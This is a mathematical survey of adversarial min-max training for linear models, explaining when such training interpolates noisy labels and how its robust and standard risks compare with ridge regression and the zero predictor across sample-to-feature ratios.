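The stopping rule is there because this comparison eventually breaks down. The ordinary gradient shrinks in proportion to the residuals, but one of the attack terms depends only on their signs and doesn't shrink, so it would catch up if training continued for long enough. The rule is also loose, since it allows a mean squared residual of v²/log n, which is a third of v² at n = 20 and 7% of v² at a million samples. The theorem therefore establishes the limit, but the simulation is better evidence that the training loss gets close to zero at realistic sample sizes.

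The simulation used heavy smoothing, with ξ = 0.5, so the adversary may have been too weak to matter. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ξ = 0, omitting the attack only at θ = 0, where the loss has no gradient. The training and test losses behaved much as they had with smoothing, although the min-max gradient now differed more from the ordinary one. With d = 5,000 this difference shrank again, as expected from the proof.

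Stopping earlier would not have helped, because there is no good model along the training path. Every iterate is a combination of the 20 training vectors, because the path starts at zero and each gradient is a combination of those vectors and the current θ. The lower bound σ² + (1 − n/d)‖θ0‖² from the previous section, which is 10.8 in the example, therefore applies along the whole path. When d is much larger than n, the path roughly follows the straight line from zero to θ̂. At ε = 0.1, the population adversarial risk on that line starts at 11.00, dips to 10.97 about a third of the way along and ends at 11.07.

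If training started somewhere other than zero, the estimate would have a component orthogonal to all the training vectors, which fitting the data never corrects. The attack does shrink this component, but slowly. Once the residuals are near zero, the component decays at a rate proportional to ε², whereas ordinary training reduces the residuals at a rate proportional to d/n. At ε = 0.1 the second rate is about 5,000 times the first. Starting at zero avoids this component but does not cause the failure, as the exact minimiser shows.

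### The exact minimiser also interpolates

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolator exactly minimises the empirical adversarial risk if and only if the attack radius is at most a certain positive threshold. Up to that threshold, the optimiser is therefore not at fault for following least squares so closely, since no other solution has a lower empirical adversarial risk. The theorem holds for every attack norm if one measures the interpolator in the dual norm.

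For ℓ2 attacks the derivation is short. At a kink, a convex function has a whole range of slopes, its subgradients, and the point is a minimum exactly when zero is among them. Each absolute residual |rᵢ| has a kink at θ̂, so its slope with respect to the prediction can be any number ρᵢ between −1 and 1. The subgradients of the empirical adversarial risk at θ̂ are

2ε‖θ̂‖ · (Xᵀρ/n + εθ̂/‖θ̂‖)

Since θ̂ is a combination of the training vectors, one can write θ̂/‖θ̂‖ = Xᵀα with α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y/‖θ̂‖. The bracket becomes Xᵀ(ρ/n + εα). The training vectors are linearly independent, so it is zero only if ρ = −nεα. This choice of ρ is allowed if none of its entries exceeds 1 in absolute value, which means

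ε ≤ 1/(n‖α‖∞)

where ‖α‖∞ is the largest entry of α in absolute value.

αᵢ is the rate at which ‖θ̂‖ changes when label i changes, so leaving a small residual δ on label i can shorten θ̂ by about |αᵢ|δ. The residual raises the empirical adversarial risk by 2ε‖θ̂‖δ/n, and the shorter parameter lowers it by 2ε²‖θ̂‖ · |αᵢ|δ. Together, these changes lower the risk only if nε|αᵢ| > 1. Below the threshold, no label satisfies this condition.

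In ridge regression, a residual of size δ adds only δ²/n to the loss, which for small δ is negligible next to the reduction in parameter norm it allows. Ridge regression therefore leaves some residual at every positive penalty and approaches the interpolator only as the penalty goes to zero. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues on isotropic data with 60 samples and 200 features, the training error of ridge regression falls gradually as the penalty decreases, while that of min-max training drops abruptly to zero when the attack radius reaches the predicted threshold. They find the same transition in four other settings, including one with real wheat genotypes. The jump occurs even with a single data point with y = 1 and ‖x‖ = 1. Along θ = ax, the square root of the adversarial risk is |1 − a| + ε|a|, which is lowest at a = 1 for any ε below 1 and at a = 0 for any ε above 1.

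How large is the threshold in high dimension? With XXᵀ ≈ dI and ‖θ̂‖ ≈ v√(n/d), the vector α is about y/(v√(nd)). The largest of n Gaussian labels is around v√(2 log n), so the threshold is roughly

√(d/n)/√(2 log n)

With n = 20 and d = 1,000 this is about 3, though it varies from sample to sample with the largest label. The robust optimum in the same example is already zero from ‖θ0‖/(c0v) ≈ 1.2 upwards. The cut-off above which min-max training itself returns zero, ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, is about 9. The example therefore has four ranges:

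| Attack radius | Best parameter on new data | Minimiser of the empirical adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 | a shrunken θ0 | fits every label exactly |
| 1.2 to about 3 | zero | fits every label exactly |
| about 3 to about 9 | zero | nonzero, but leaves residuals |
| above about 9 | zero | zero |

In the second range, at ε = 2 (about 6% of the length of a typical feature vector), it is best to ignore the features and predict zero. Min-max training instead fits all 20 labels, including their noise. The resulting predictor has an empirical adversarial risk of about 0.9 but a population adversarial risk of about 16.6, compared with 11 for predicting zero.

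Adding features makes the mismatch worse, because both cut-offs for the trained parameter grow with d/n, while the population cut-off can't exceed 1/c0 ≈ 1.25 when Σ = I. The upper cut-off for the trained parameter grows like √(d/n), and the lower one grows more slowly by a factor of √(2 log n). A larger training radius doesn't help much either, because by the time it is large enough to prevent interpolation, the best model for that radius is the zero model.

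### Robustness without accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues present the growing threshold as good news. If the interpolator solves the min-max problem for a larger radius, it should resist larger attacks on new data, and they prove a bound to that effect. With ε for the radius at test time and ε̄ for the threshold,

√(population adversarial risk) − √(standard risk) ≤ (ε/ε̄) · √(empirical adversarial risk at radius ε̄)

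This is consistent with Lemma 1. The empirical adversarial risk of an interpolator at radius ε̄ is ε̄²‖θ̂‖², so the right-hand side of the bound is ε‖θ̂‖. In the worked example at ε = 0.1 it is 0.047, and the actual difference is 0.038. The attack does little extra damage to a model whose predictions are nearly constant. But the bound only compares two risks on new data. It does not limit the standard risk, which here is 10.82 out of a possible 11 or so.

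The good news matters more when the standard risk is low, and whether it is low depends on Σ. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that also determine the labels. In this example, as the number of features grows beyond n, the minimum-norm interpolator's standard risk and its risk under ℓ2 attacks both keep falling.

To see why, consider a simplified version in which one hidden variable z has variance 1, each feature equals z plus independent noise of variance 1, and the label equals z plus noise of variance 1. With n = 20 and d = 1,000, an approximate calculation puts the interpolator's standard risk at about 1.07 and its adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 at about 1.1, while predicting zero gives 2. Lemma 1 doesn't apply because the features share a direction whose variance, 1,001, grows with d. Twenty samples are enough to learn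 one coefficient along that direction, and fitting the label noise with the other 999 directions adds little to the risk. The empirical adversarial risk, about 0.0002, is still far below the population risk, but the gap is now roughly the noise variance instead of v².

Statisticians call this benign overfitting. A large d/n alone therefore does not make min-max training fail. The failure in Lemma 1 also requires that the features vary by comparable amounts in all directions, so that there are many more directions to learn than samples. The wheat data of Ribeiro and colleagues may be closer to the benign case. On unaltered test data with 1,000 genetic features, tuned Lasso (least squares with an ℓ1 penalty) and tuned ℓ∞ adversarial training clearly outperformed the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. With more features, the three methods performed similarly.

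### Attacks that shift every feature

The effect of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of θ. When Σ = I, the minimum-norm interpolator spreads its weight over all d coordinates, and its ℓ1 norm is about c0√d · ‖θ̂‖₂ ≈ c0v√n, which does not depend on d. In the worked example this norm is about 11.8, compared with 10 for θ0. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the interpolator's empirical adversarial risk therefore does not tend to zero as d grows.

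A fixed ℓ∞ radius ε allows a very strong attack in high dimension, though, because shifting each of d features by ε moves the input by ε√d in ℓ2 norm. Xing and colleagues consider radii of order 1/√d, which keep that distance bounded. They remark that the minimal training loss then converges to zero as d/n grows, while the population adversarial risk converges to v².

For the minimum-norm interpolator, this follows from the ℓ2 results. If the ℓ∞ radius is a/√d, every change the adversary can make has ℓ2 length at most a. At any θ, the risk under the ℓ∞ attack therefore lies between the risk without an attack and the risk under an ℓ2 attack of radius a. At θ̂, both bounds tend to zero on the training sample and to v² on new data.

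The exact minimiser is a different parameter. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for small ℓ∞ attacks, it is the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. This holds up to a threshold radius, which they show is at least the smallest singular value of X divided by n√d. In the worked example this lower bound is about 0.043, or 1.4/√d, so the minimiser still fits the training data exactly under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1/√d.

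Whether this interpolator fails on new data depends on θ0. If θ0 points in a random direction, no method can estimate its component orthogonal to the training vectors. The expected standard risk of the ℓ∞ minimiser is then also at least σ² + (1 − n/d)‖θ0‖², a bound that tends to v². If θ0 has only a small number s of nonzero coefficients and there is no noise, the smallest-ℓ1 interpolator can recover it exactly even when d is far above n. Its population adversarial risk at radius a/√d is then at most a²s‖θ0‖²/d, which tends to zero. The remark of Xing and colleagues therefore needs an assumption that rules out such θ0 if it is read as a claim about the exact minimiser.

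## What happens when the number of features is proportional to the number of samples?

In many data sets, the number of features is within a factor of ten of the number of samples. The arguments so far don't cover these data sets well, because uniform convergence requires n to be much larger than d, and the limit in Lemma 1 requires d to be much larger than n. When n and d grow together with d/n fixed, the gap between the two risks tends to a constant. This constant can be larger than v², so min-max training can do much worse than predicting zero.

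The minimum-norm interpolator illustrates the gap between empirical and population adversarial risk. In the running example (‖θ0‖ = 1, σ = 1, Σ = I, ε = 0.5) with d = 2n, the formulas of the previous section give it a squared length of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and a standard risk of 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Its empirical adversarial risk is therefore 0.25 · 1.5 = 0.375. Its population adversarial risk is about 4.42, compared with about 1.76 for the robust optimum and 2 for the zero model.

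The interpolator does worse here than with far more features because of the noise term σ²n/(d − n). When d is much larger than n, the fit to the noise spreads over so many directions that it barely affects new predictions. With twice as many features as samples (d = 2n), the noise term adds σ² to the standard risk.

At a fixed radius, though, the interpolator is not the min-max solution in this limit. It minimises the empirical adversarial risk only up to the radius 1/(n‖α‖∞), which depends on the largest of the n entries of α in absolute value. In the running example, with d = 2n, the entries of nα behave like Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1.29. The threshold is therefore about 0.24 for n = 500 and about 0.16 for a million samples, and it falls towards zero as n grows. At ε = 0.5 the minimiser does not fit some of the labels exactly, and its risk is harder to find.

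### The setting

Javanmard and colleagues did this work for isotropic Gaussian features, Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks. In their setup ‖θ0‖² and the noise variance grow in proportion to d, and they divide all risks by d. Keeping ‖θ0‖ and σ fixed without dividing the risks is equivalent, because multiplying θ0 and the noise by √d multiplies the fitted parameter by √d and every risk by d. The numbers below use this second, simpler version. The attack radius is the same in both versions and stays fixed as d grows.

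### From a random matrix to five numbers

The proof starts with the closed form of the loss, (|r| + ε‖θ‖)², which removes the adversary from the problem. The remaining minimisation over d weights depends on the n × d random matrix X in a complicated way.

The second step replaces this matrix with two random vectors. If z = θ − θ0 is the parameter error and w is the vector of the n noise terms, the residuals are r = w − Xz. Javanmard and colleagues treat the residuals as free variables and enforce this equation with a vector q of multipliers, one for each training point. Training then amounts to minimising over z and r and maximising over q. The closed form had removed one maximisation and this adds another, but X now appears only in the term qᵀXz.

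For fixed q and z, this term is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation ‖q‖ · ‖z‖. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem permits replacing it by

‖z‖ · gᵀq + ‖q‖ · hᵀz

where g is a vector of n independent standard Gaussian variables and h is a vector of d more. With n = 500 and d = 1,000, the number of random entries falls from 500,000 to 1,500.

An inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s helps explain why the replacement leaves the answer unchanged. It bounds the min-max value of one problem by that of the other, but only from one side. If the problem is convex in z and concave in q, the minimum and maximum can be swapped, and applying the inequality to the swapped problem gives the bound from the other side. The two values then have the same limit, and so do the lengths of the two minimisers. The theorem also requires z and q to stay in bounded sets, so Javanmard and colleagues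 impose bounds too large to affect the solution.

The third step gets rid of the vectors. In the simpler problem, the direction of q matters only through its inner product with one other vector. The best direction is along that vector, so only the length of q is left to choose. The same trick works for z. What remains of g, h and w are lengths and averages, and these converge to constants. The final problem has five scalar variables:

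- α is the length of θ̂ − θ0.
- β is the length of the multiplier vector q.
- γ is the length of the gradient, with respect to θ, of the terms that the attack adds to the loss.
- τ_g and τ_h are helper variables. They come from writing a length a as the minimum over τ of a²/(2τ) + τ/2, which is easier to handle than a itself.

The objective is convex in α and τ_g and concave in the other three variables. Theorem 3.3 states that its solution is unique for every ε > 0 and every ratio n/d, but for ε = 0 the theorem requires n > d. Gradient descent on the five variables can find the solution in moments.

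### What the solution says about the trained model

A sixth number, τ*, follows from the other five through a single equation. The theorem then gives two limits:

standard risk of θ̂ → σ² + α²

‖θ̂‖ → (τ*/(εk)) · √(σ² + α²), where k = τ_g/β

When Σ = I, the population adversarial risk depends only on these two quantities, so inserting them into the population formula gives the risk's limit (Corollary 3.4). The corollary allows the test radius to differ from the training radius ε.

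An intermediate lemma of the proof also shows what k and τ* mean. Let e be a random variable with the distribution of a residual on a new point. The training residuals are distributed like e after it is moved towards zero by kε‖θ̂‖, stopping at zero, and then divided by 1 + k. Every training point for which |e| is below kε‖θ̂‖ is therefore fitted exactly. The number τ* is this cut-off divided by the standard deviation of e, so the share of labels fitted exactly is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −τ* and τ*. The theory thus describes a state between ordinary regression, which fits no label exactly, and interpolation, which fits all of them.

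Solving the limit equations numerically for the running example, with ε = 0.5 in both training and testing, gives these values:

| Samples per feature n/d | Labels fitted exactly | Empirical adversarial risk | Standard risk | Population adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.37 | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.94 | 1.88 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.35 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.68 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
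| unlimited | 0% | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

With d = 2n, k is about 4, so even the labels that training does not fit exactly have small residuals. The min-max solution is only slightly better than the interpolator, with a population risk of 4.20 instead of 4.42. The gap between its empirical and population risk is 3.8, almost twice v². This gap shrinks to 2.4 with as many samples as features and to 0.16 with ten samples per feature. With two samples per feature, which many practitioners would not consider high-dimensional, the trained model is still worse under attack than a model that predicts zero.

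### The trade-off curves

Javanmard and colleagues were mainly interested in the conflict between standard and adversarial risk. They first asked which combinations of the two are the best attainable with unlimited data and computing power. Minimising λ · (standard risk) + (adversarial risk) for every weight λ ≥ 0 gives these combinations, and when Σ = I each minimiser is θ0 scaled down. In the running example, which has the same signal, noise and test radius as their simulation, the minimisers range from θ0 to the robust optimum, 0.52θ0.

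They then compare this with the results of min-max training on a finite sample. The test radius stays at 0.5 while the training radius varies, which gives one curve for each ratio n/d. They also train models by gradient descent with d = 1,000 and compute their risks from the population formula. These points lie close to the theoretical curves, so the limit already describes the risks well at a thousand features.

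All the curves lie above the best attainable one and approach it as n/d grows. Theorem 3.5 states this as a limit: for every point on the best attainable curve, some training radius reaches it when first n and d go to infinity together and then n/d goes to infinity. There is a simple reason for this. With unlimited data, the empirical adversarial risk at training radius ε becomes the population risk at that radius, and its minimiser is θ0 shrunk by an amount that increases with ε. As ε goes from 0 to the test radius, the minimiser passes through every parameter on the curve. (The explicit formula for the matching radius in the paper's proof gives about 0.42 at the end of the curve in this example, where the answer has to be 0.5. It seems to contain an algebra error, but the simple argument doesn't need the formula.)

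The theorem does not cover any fixed ratio n/d, however large. At ten samples per feature, the population risk is 1.84, already fairly close to the optimum of 1.76, but at two samples per feature it is far from the optimum.

### The training radius is a tuning parameter

Training against the attack expected at test time is the right choice for the adversarial risk with unlimited data, but usually not with limited data. The attack acts as a penalty on ‖θ‖, and a model fitted to few samples needs a stronger penalty because noise contributes more to ‖θ‖. The following table gives the population adversarial risk at test radius 0.5 for different training radii, again from the limit equations. A training radius of 0 means least squares, or the minimum-norm interpolator if d exceeds n.

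| n/d | Training radius 0 | Training radius 0.5 | Best training radius | Risk at the best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.42 | 4.20 | 1.98 or more | 2.00 |
| 1 | unbounded | 3.32 | about 1.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 2.31 | about 1.0 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 1.84 | about 0.6 | 1.83 |
| unlimited | 2.05 | 1.76 | 0.5 | 1.76 |

The large population risks in the earlier table result partly from a badly chosen training radius. With two samples per feature, doubling the training radius lowers the risk from 2.31 to 1.97. One can't find this better radius from the training loss, because the model trained at radius 0.5 has, by definition, the lowest empirical adversarial risk at that radius. Finding it requires held-out data, or a formula like this one and estimates of ‖θ0‖ and σ.

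With d = 2n, the best radius is so large that training returns zero. No other method can beat zero in this example without some prior knowledge of θ0, so this isn't a weakness of min-max training. By the same small-step argument that gave the cut-off for the robust optimum, a parameter θ can have lower risk than the zero parameter only if the cosine of the angle between θ and θ0 exceeds εc0v/‖θ0‖, which is 0.56 here. If θ0 points in a random direction, ridge regression with the best penalty has the highest expected cosine of all estimators, and with d = 2n it reaches only 0.47. It passes 0.56 once n is above about 0.79d, and below that ratio the data don't contain enough information about θ0 to make a useful prediction under this attack.

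Min-max training at the test radius makes the parameter too large. The best squared length would be zero, but the trained parameter has a squared length of about 1.4, which is larger than that of θ0.

### Effects on unaltered data

In the proportional regime, adversarial training can either raise or lower accuracy on unaltered data, despite its reputation for lowering it. The effect depends on the number of samples per feature. For n < d, Javanmard and colleagues find that the standard risk falls as the training radius grows from zero to moderate values, and that it falls fastest when n is close to d. In the running example, training at radius 0.5 reduces the standard risk from 2.5 to 2.40 for d = 2n and from 2.0 to 1.42 for n = 2d, but increases it from 1.11 to 1.25 for n = 10d.

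Their explanation is the usual one for a penalty. It lowers the variance of the estimate and adds bias, and when samples are scarce the variance is the larger problem. They also calculate how the standard risk changes for small ε when n > d. Writing ρ for n/d, the limit is

ρσ²/(ρ − 1) − ε · 2c0σ³ρ^(3/2) / ((ρ − 1)² √(σ² + (ρ − 1)‖θ0‖²)) + O(ε²)

The coefficient of ε is negative for every finite ρ if there is any noise. Training against a sufficiently weak attack therefore always helps on unaltered data, even when samples are plentiful, but the benefit quickly becomes negligible as ρ grows. In the running example, the initial slope is −3.2 at two samples per feature and −0.2 at ten. According to the paper, adversarial training with ten samples per feature starts to hurt at a radius of about 0.15.

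So when data are scarce, there is at first no trade-off between standard and adversarial risk. Raising the training radius from 0 to 0.5 lowers both at every ratio in the tables up to n = 2d. A trade-off appears only once the penalty has removed most of the variance.

### Double descent

For least squares, the standard risk is σ²n/(n − d) when d is below n. It grows without bound as d approaches n, then falls once d exceeds n and the estimator becomes the minimum-norm interpolator. This shape, called double descent, also occurs in other models, such as regression on random features. The peak arises because XᵀX is nearly singular when n and d are almost equal, so fitting the noise requires a parameter vector with a very large norm.

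Javanmard and colleagues plot the same curve for min-max training at several radii. The curve still peaks near d = n for small ε, and the peak moves to larger d/n as ε increases. In the running example with ε = 0.5, the limit equations give a peak near d = 1.7n, with a standard risk of about 2.5. The risk then declines towards v² = 2 as d/n grows.

The share of labels that training fits exactly suggests why the peak moves. This share is 27% at d = n and about three quarters near the peak. When d is only slightly above n, an interpolating parameter has a very large norm. The attack raises the training loss more when the norm is larger, so training leaves residuals. As d/n increases, an exact fit requires a smaller norm, and training fits more labels exactly, but the norm is still large enough to increase the risk on new data.

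Javanmard and colleagues note that the lowest standard risk in this model occurs when there are more samples than features. Double descent is therefore not an argument for using more features here. ‖θ0‖ stays the same along the curve, so adding features spreads the same amount of signal over more coefficients.

### Other attacks and correlated features

These exact results assume isotropic features (Σ = I) and ℓ2 attacks. Javanmard and colleagues state that their analysis extends to correlated Gaussian features, but they omit the derivation because it is more involved. Dohmatob and Scetbon, however, write that Gordon's inequality gives no analytic results when the attack isn't Euclidean or the features aren't isotropic.

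Their own analysis covers every attack norm and every Σ, up to constant factors. Like the best attainable curve above, it concerns only the population trade-off, not estimation from a finite sample. They ask how low the adversarial risk can be among models whose excess standard risk, ‖θ − θ0‖²_Σ, is at most a given fraction of ‖θ0‖²_Σ. For some λ between 0 and ε², the model that minimises ‖θ − θ0‖²_Σ + λ‖θ‖², with the dual norm in the second term, comes within a constant factor of that minimum. The choice λ = ε², which is nearly optimal for robustness alone, sets what they call the free-lunch threshold. If the permitted excess risk is at least that of the model with λ = ε², the accuracy requirement raises the lowest achievable adversarial risk by at most a constant factor. In the running example this model is 0.8θ0, and its excess risk is only 4% of ‖θ0‖², so someone who knows θ0 can be almost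 as robust as possible and lose very little accuracy. The much larger losses in the tables come from having to estimate θ0.

Other authors have applied the convex Gaussian minimax theorem to related problems with d/n fixed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) uses it for estimators that guard against every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the sample. For the type-1 distance, the squared error of the estimate converges to a value computable from a problem with four scalars. Stefansson and colleagues show that min-max training corresponds to the ∞-Wasserstein distance, so the type-1 estimator is closely related but not identical to the one min-max training produces.

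The theory is more developed for classification. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) derives limiting errors for ℓp attacks on isotropic features and, for correlated features, considers attacks measured in a Mahalanobis norm, which allows larger changes in some directions than in others. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) adds a model in which the observed features are transformations of hidden variables, and describes exactly how min-max training performs in that model. None of these works gives the corresponding limit for squared loss under an ℓ∞ attack, where sparsity should matter most.

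Sabelli treats correlated features, squared loss and ℓ2 attacks, with a number of samples proportional to d, but for a different algorithm, stochastic gradient descent that draws a new sample at every step and never reuses one. As d grows, the adversarial risk during training concentrates around a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations. If the algorithm converges, its limit is the solution of a ridge regression whose penalty satisfies a fixed-point equation, much like the robust optimum.

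Because the algorithm uses each sample only once, each step follows the gradient of the population adversarial risk plus some noise. There is no fixed training set whose labels the model could fit exactly, so the gap between low training risk and high population risk in the tables above does not arise here. However, the algorithm can take only as many steps as there are samples. When d = 2n, that is one step for every two features.

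## Can min-max training produce a less robust model than a simpler method?

Min-max training can produce a less robust model than a simpler method for two separate reasons. It often returns an interpolator, which may be less robust than a model that leaves some training error. Training on attacked inputs may also reduce robustness by taking weight away from the features that matter. The evidence on interpolation comes mainly from regression, and the evidence on attacked inputs comes from classification.

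### What determines the adversarial risk

Ribeiro and Schön note that the cross term in the population adversarial risk is at most 2ε‖θ‖ times the square root of the standard risk, which can't exceed the sum of the other two terms. Hence

standard risk + ε²‖θ‖² ≤ population adversarial risk ≤ 2 · (standard risk + ε²‖θ‖²)

The bound holds for any attack norm, any distribution of the data and any way of fitting θ. The adversarial risk therefore depends, up to a factor of 2, only on how well the model predicts unaltered data and how large θ is.

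With isotropic features, the standard risk and the squared length of the least-squares estimate both show double descent and peak at d = n, so the ℓ2 adversarial risk must peak there too. When d is below n, the squared length is about ‖θ0‖² + σ²d/(n − d). One of the paper's simulations uses ‖θ0‖² = 2 and σ = 1. With these values and ε = 2, the population formula gives an adversarial risk of 14.4 for d = n/10, 18.8 for d = 2n and 7.2 for d = 10n.

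More features thus make this model more robust, but only because they shrink it towards zero. Predicting zero has a risk of 3 here.

ℓ∞ attacks can behave very differently. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which the label has variance 1 and each feature is the label plus independent noise of variance 1, divided by √d. The division keeps the typical length of the feature vector the same for every d. A model with all weights equal to 1/√d predicts the average of d noisy copies of the label, so its standard risk is only 1/d. Its ℓ1 norm is √d, however, so its risk under an ℓ∞ attack is at least ε²d. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, the standard risk is 0.0001 and the adversarial risk is about 100.

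The adversarial risk grows here because the attack is large relative to the features. Interpolation isn't the cause, since this model fits no noise. A typical feature in the example has size 0.014, and the adversary can shift each one by 0.1. Dividing the features by √(log d) instead keeps the size of the largest feature roughly constant. The ℓ1 norm is then only √(log d), and the adversarial risk hardly grows. Ribeiro and Schön point out that the same mismatch, an ℓ∞ attack with a radius proportional to the ℓ2 length of the input, occurs in influential examples of adversarial vulnerability.

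### Interpolation without noise

Noise in the labels is the obvious reason to avoid an exact fit. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, show that a ridge penalty can improve robustness even when the labels contain none. They work in the proportional regime with isotropic Gaussian features and ‖θ0‖ = 1. The adversary may only make changes orthogonal to θ0. Such changes never alter the true prediction, so θ0 has an adversarial risk of zero. Writing θ⊥ for the part of θ orthogonal to θ0, the risk is

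population adversarial risk = ‖θ − θ0‖² + 2εc0‖θ⊥‖ · ‖θ − θ0‖ + ε²‖θ⊥‖²

The table compares the minimum-norm interpolator with ridge regression at ε = 0.4, using the paper's limit formulas for d = 4n. The third row, which is not part of the paper's comparison, shows the interpolator with every weight halved.

| Estimator | Squared error along θ0 | ‖θ⊥‖² | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
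| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Half the interpolator | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Zero | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ridge penalty shrinks the estimate's component along θ0, but it shrinks the orthogonal component faster. On unaltered data, errors in the two components count equally, and the best penalty is zero. Under attack, the orthogonal component counts more, so some shrinkage helps. Scaling the interpolator by one half works slightly better than ridge regression, which shows that the interpolator's problem is its length rather than its direction.

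Ridge lowers the adversarial risk by only about 6% at d = 4n and about 3% at d = 2n, and Donhauser and colleagues choose the penalty with knowledge of the population risk. The effect matters because it occurs even without noise. Their simulations with n = 1,000 closely follow the formulas.

They leave min-max training out of this comparison because they say ordinary ℓ2 attacks prevent a regression from interpolating and so act like a ridge penalty. That is true only above the threshold radius that Ribeiro and colleagues derived, which is about 0.5 in this example, where n = 1,000 and d = 4,000. Min-max training at the test radius of 0.4 therefore returns the interpolator, which is less robust than tuned ridge regression and even than predicting zero. A training radius well above 0.5 would also shrink the estimate, so the comparison is partly between a tuned method and an untuned one.

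For classification, Donhauser and colleagues do study adversarial training, because a linear classifier only needs the right sign on each training point and can often get it even when the points are attacked. They used 1,000 samples, 8,000 features, labels equal to the sign of the first feature and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1. Weakening a ridge penalty far beyond the point where the classifier got every attacked training point right raised both its standard error and its robust error, which is the share of new points that an adversary can get misclassified. Flipping enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible lowered the robust error of unpenalised training. They don't recommend this, since a tuned penalty still did better.

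### When overfitting is benign only on unaltered data

Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that, under benign overfitting, the minimum-norm interpolator of a linear model is always vulnerable to attacks, even if the true parameter is robust.

In the earlier example with one hidden variable, 20 samples and 1,000 features, the interpolator predicts unaltered data well, but its length is 0.14, while the best parameter for unaltered data has length 0.03. Most of the extra length comes from fitting the label noise. It adds little error on unaltered data, but an adversary can align a single change to the features with all of it. The next table shows approximate values at ε = 2, which is under 5% of the length of a typical feature vector.

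| Parameter | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best parameter for unaltered data | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Ridge, λ = 250 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| Zero | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The threshold radius is about 3 here, so min-max training at ε = 2 almost always returns the interpolator. Ridge regression is clearly more robust, and its standard risk is practically no higher.

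Hao and Zhang also prove that, under suitable conditions, no single ridge penalty makes both the standard and the adversarial risk small. The hidden-variable example evidently doesn't meet those conditions, because λ = 250 does well on both. Their other finding, that the interpolator is vulnerable, is therefore more general.

These results do not show that every interpolator is fragile. Peng and Yang object that earlier theory covers only particular interpolators and leaves open whether others are more robust. The objection matters less for min-max training under ℓ2 attacks, because below the threshold this training returns only the minimum-norm interpolator.

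### Attacks aimed at the signal

Training on attacked inputs can also produce a less robust model than another interpolating method. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) prove this for a linear classifier in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. Their result concerns perceptible changes directed at the signal, such as a shadow falling on the object in a photograph. It does not cover regression or the small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks studied in most of the literature.

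In this model, the label y is +1 or −1 and the first feature equals ay, for some a > 0. The other d − 1 features are standard Gaussian noise. The labels are noiseless, since the sign of the first feature gives the class. The adversary can change only the first feature, and by less than a, so an attack never alters the true class. A classifier that uses only the first feature makes no errors, even under attack.

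With fewer than d − 1 samples, the noise features alone can separate the two classes in the training data. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training point as far as possible from the decision boundary. Let m be the largest margin achievable with the noise features alone. The max-margin classifier's weight on the first feature is proportional to a, and its vector of weights on the noise features has length proportional to m.

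Training against an attack of radius ε shifts the first feature of every training point from ±a to ±(a − ε). This is the same as ordinary training on data with a weaker signal, so the weight on the signal falls to a − ε while the noise weights stay the same. For an attack of radius ε′ on new data, this gives

robust error = Φ(−(a − ε)(a − ε′)/m)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below t. The error rises with every increase in the training radius ε, whatever the test radius is.

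Clarysse and colleagues simulate the case a = 6, d = 1,000, n = 50 and ε′ = 4, for which m is about 4.4. The formula gives a robust error of about 0.3% after standard training and about 18% after training at radius 4. With 500 samples, m is only about 1 and both errors are practically zero. The harm therefore occurs only when the sample is small and the attack is directed. With very few samples it also disappears, because standard training fails to learn the signal too.

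Clarysse and colleagues attribute the harm to a rise in standard error, the error on unaltered data, that outweighs a drop in susceptibility, the share of predictions that an attack can change. This explanation fits their image experiments and the case of a weaker signal. At a = 6, though, the adversarially trained classifier's standard error is still only about 0.3%, so nearly all of its extra errors are successful attacks, which testing on unaltered data would not reveal.

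The same mechanism is more extreme in regression. If an attack can change only the first feature, the worst loss at a point is (|r| + ε|θ₁|)², where θ₁ is the weight on that feature. When d − 1 ≥ n, the other features can fit all the labels exactly, so the minimum empirical adversarial risk is zero, and every minimiser fits the labels exactly with θ₁ = 0. Min-max training therefore discards the only informative feature at any positive radius. With a = 6, d = 1,000 and n = 50, the minimiser with the smallest norm has a risk of about 1.05 at ε = 4, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator and 1 for predicting zero.

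### The image experiments

Clarysse and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave the same way. Their main data set, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. They fine-tuned networks already trained on a large image collection. One attack brightened or darkened the bird by up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and another blurred the bird as if it were moving. Both left the background unchanged, and a person could still recognise the bird.

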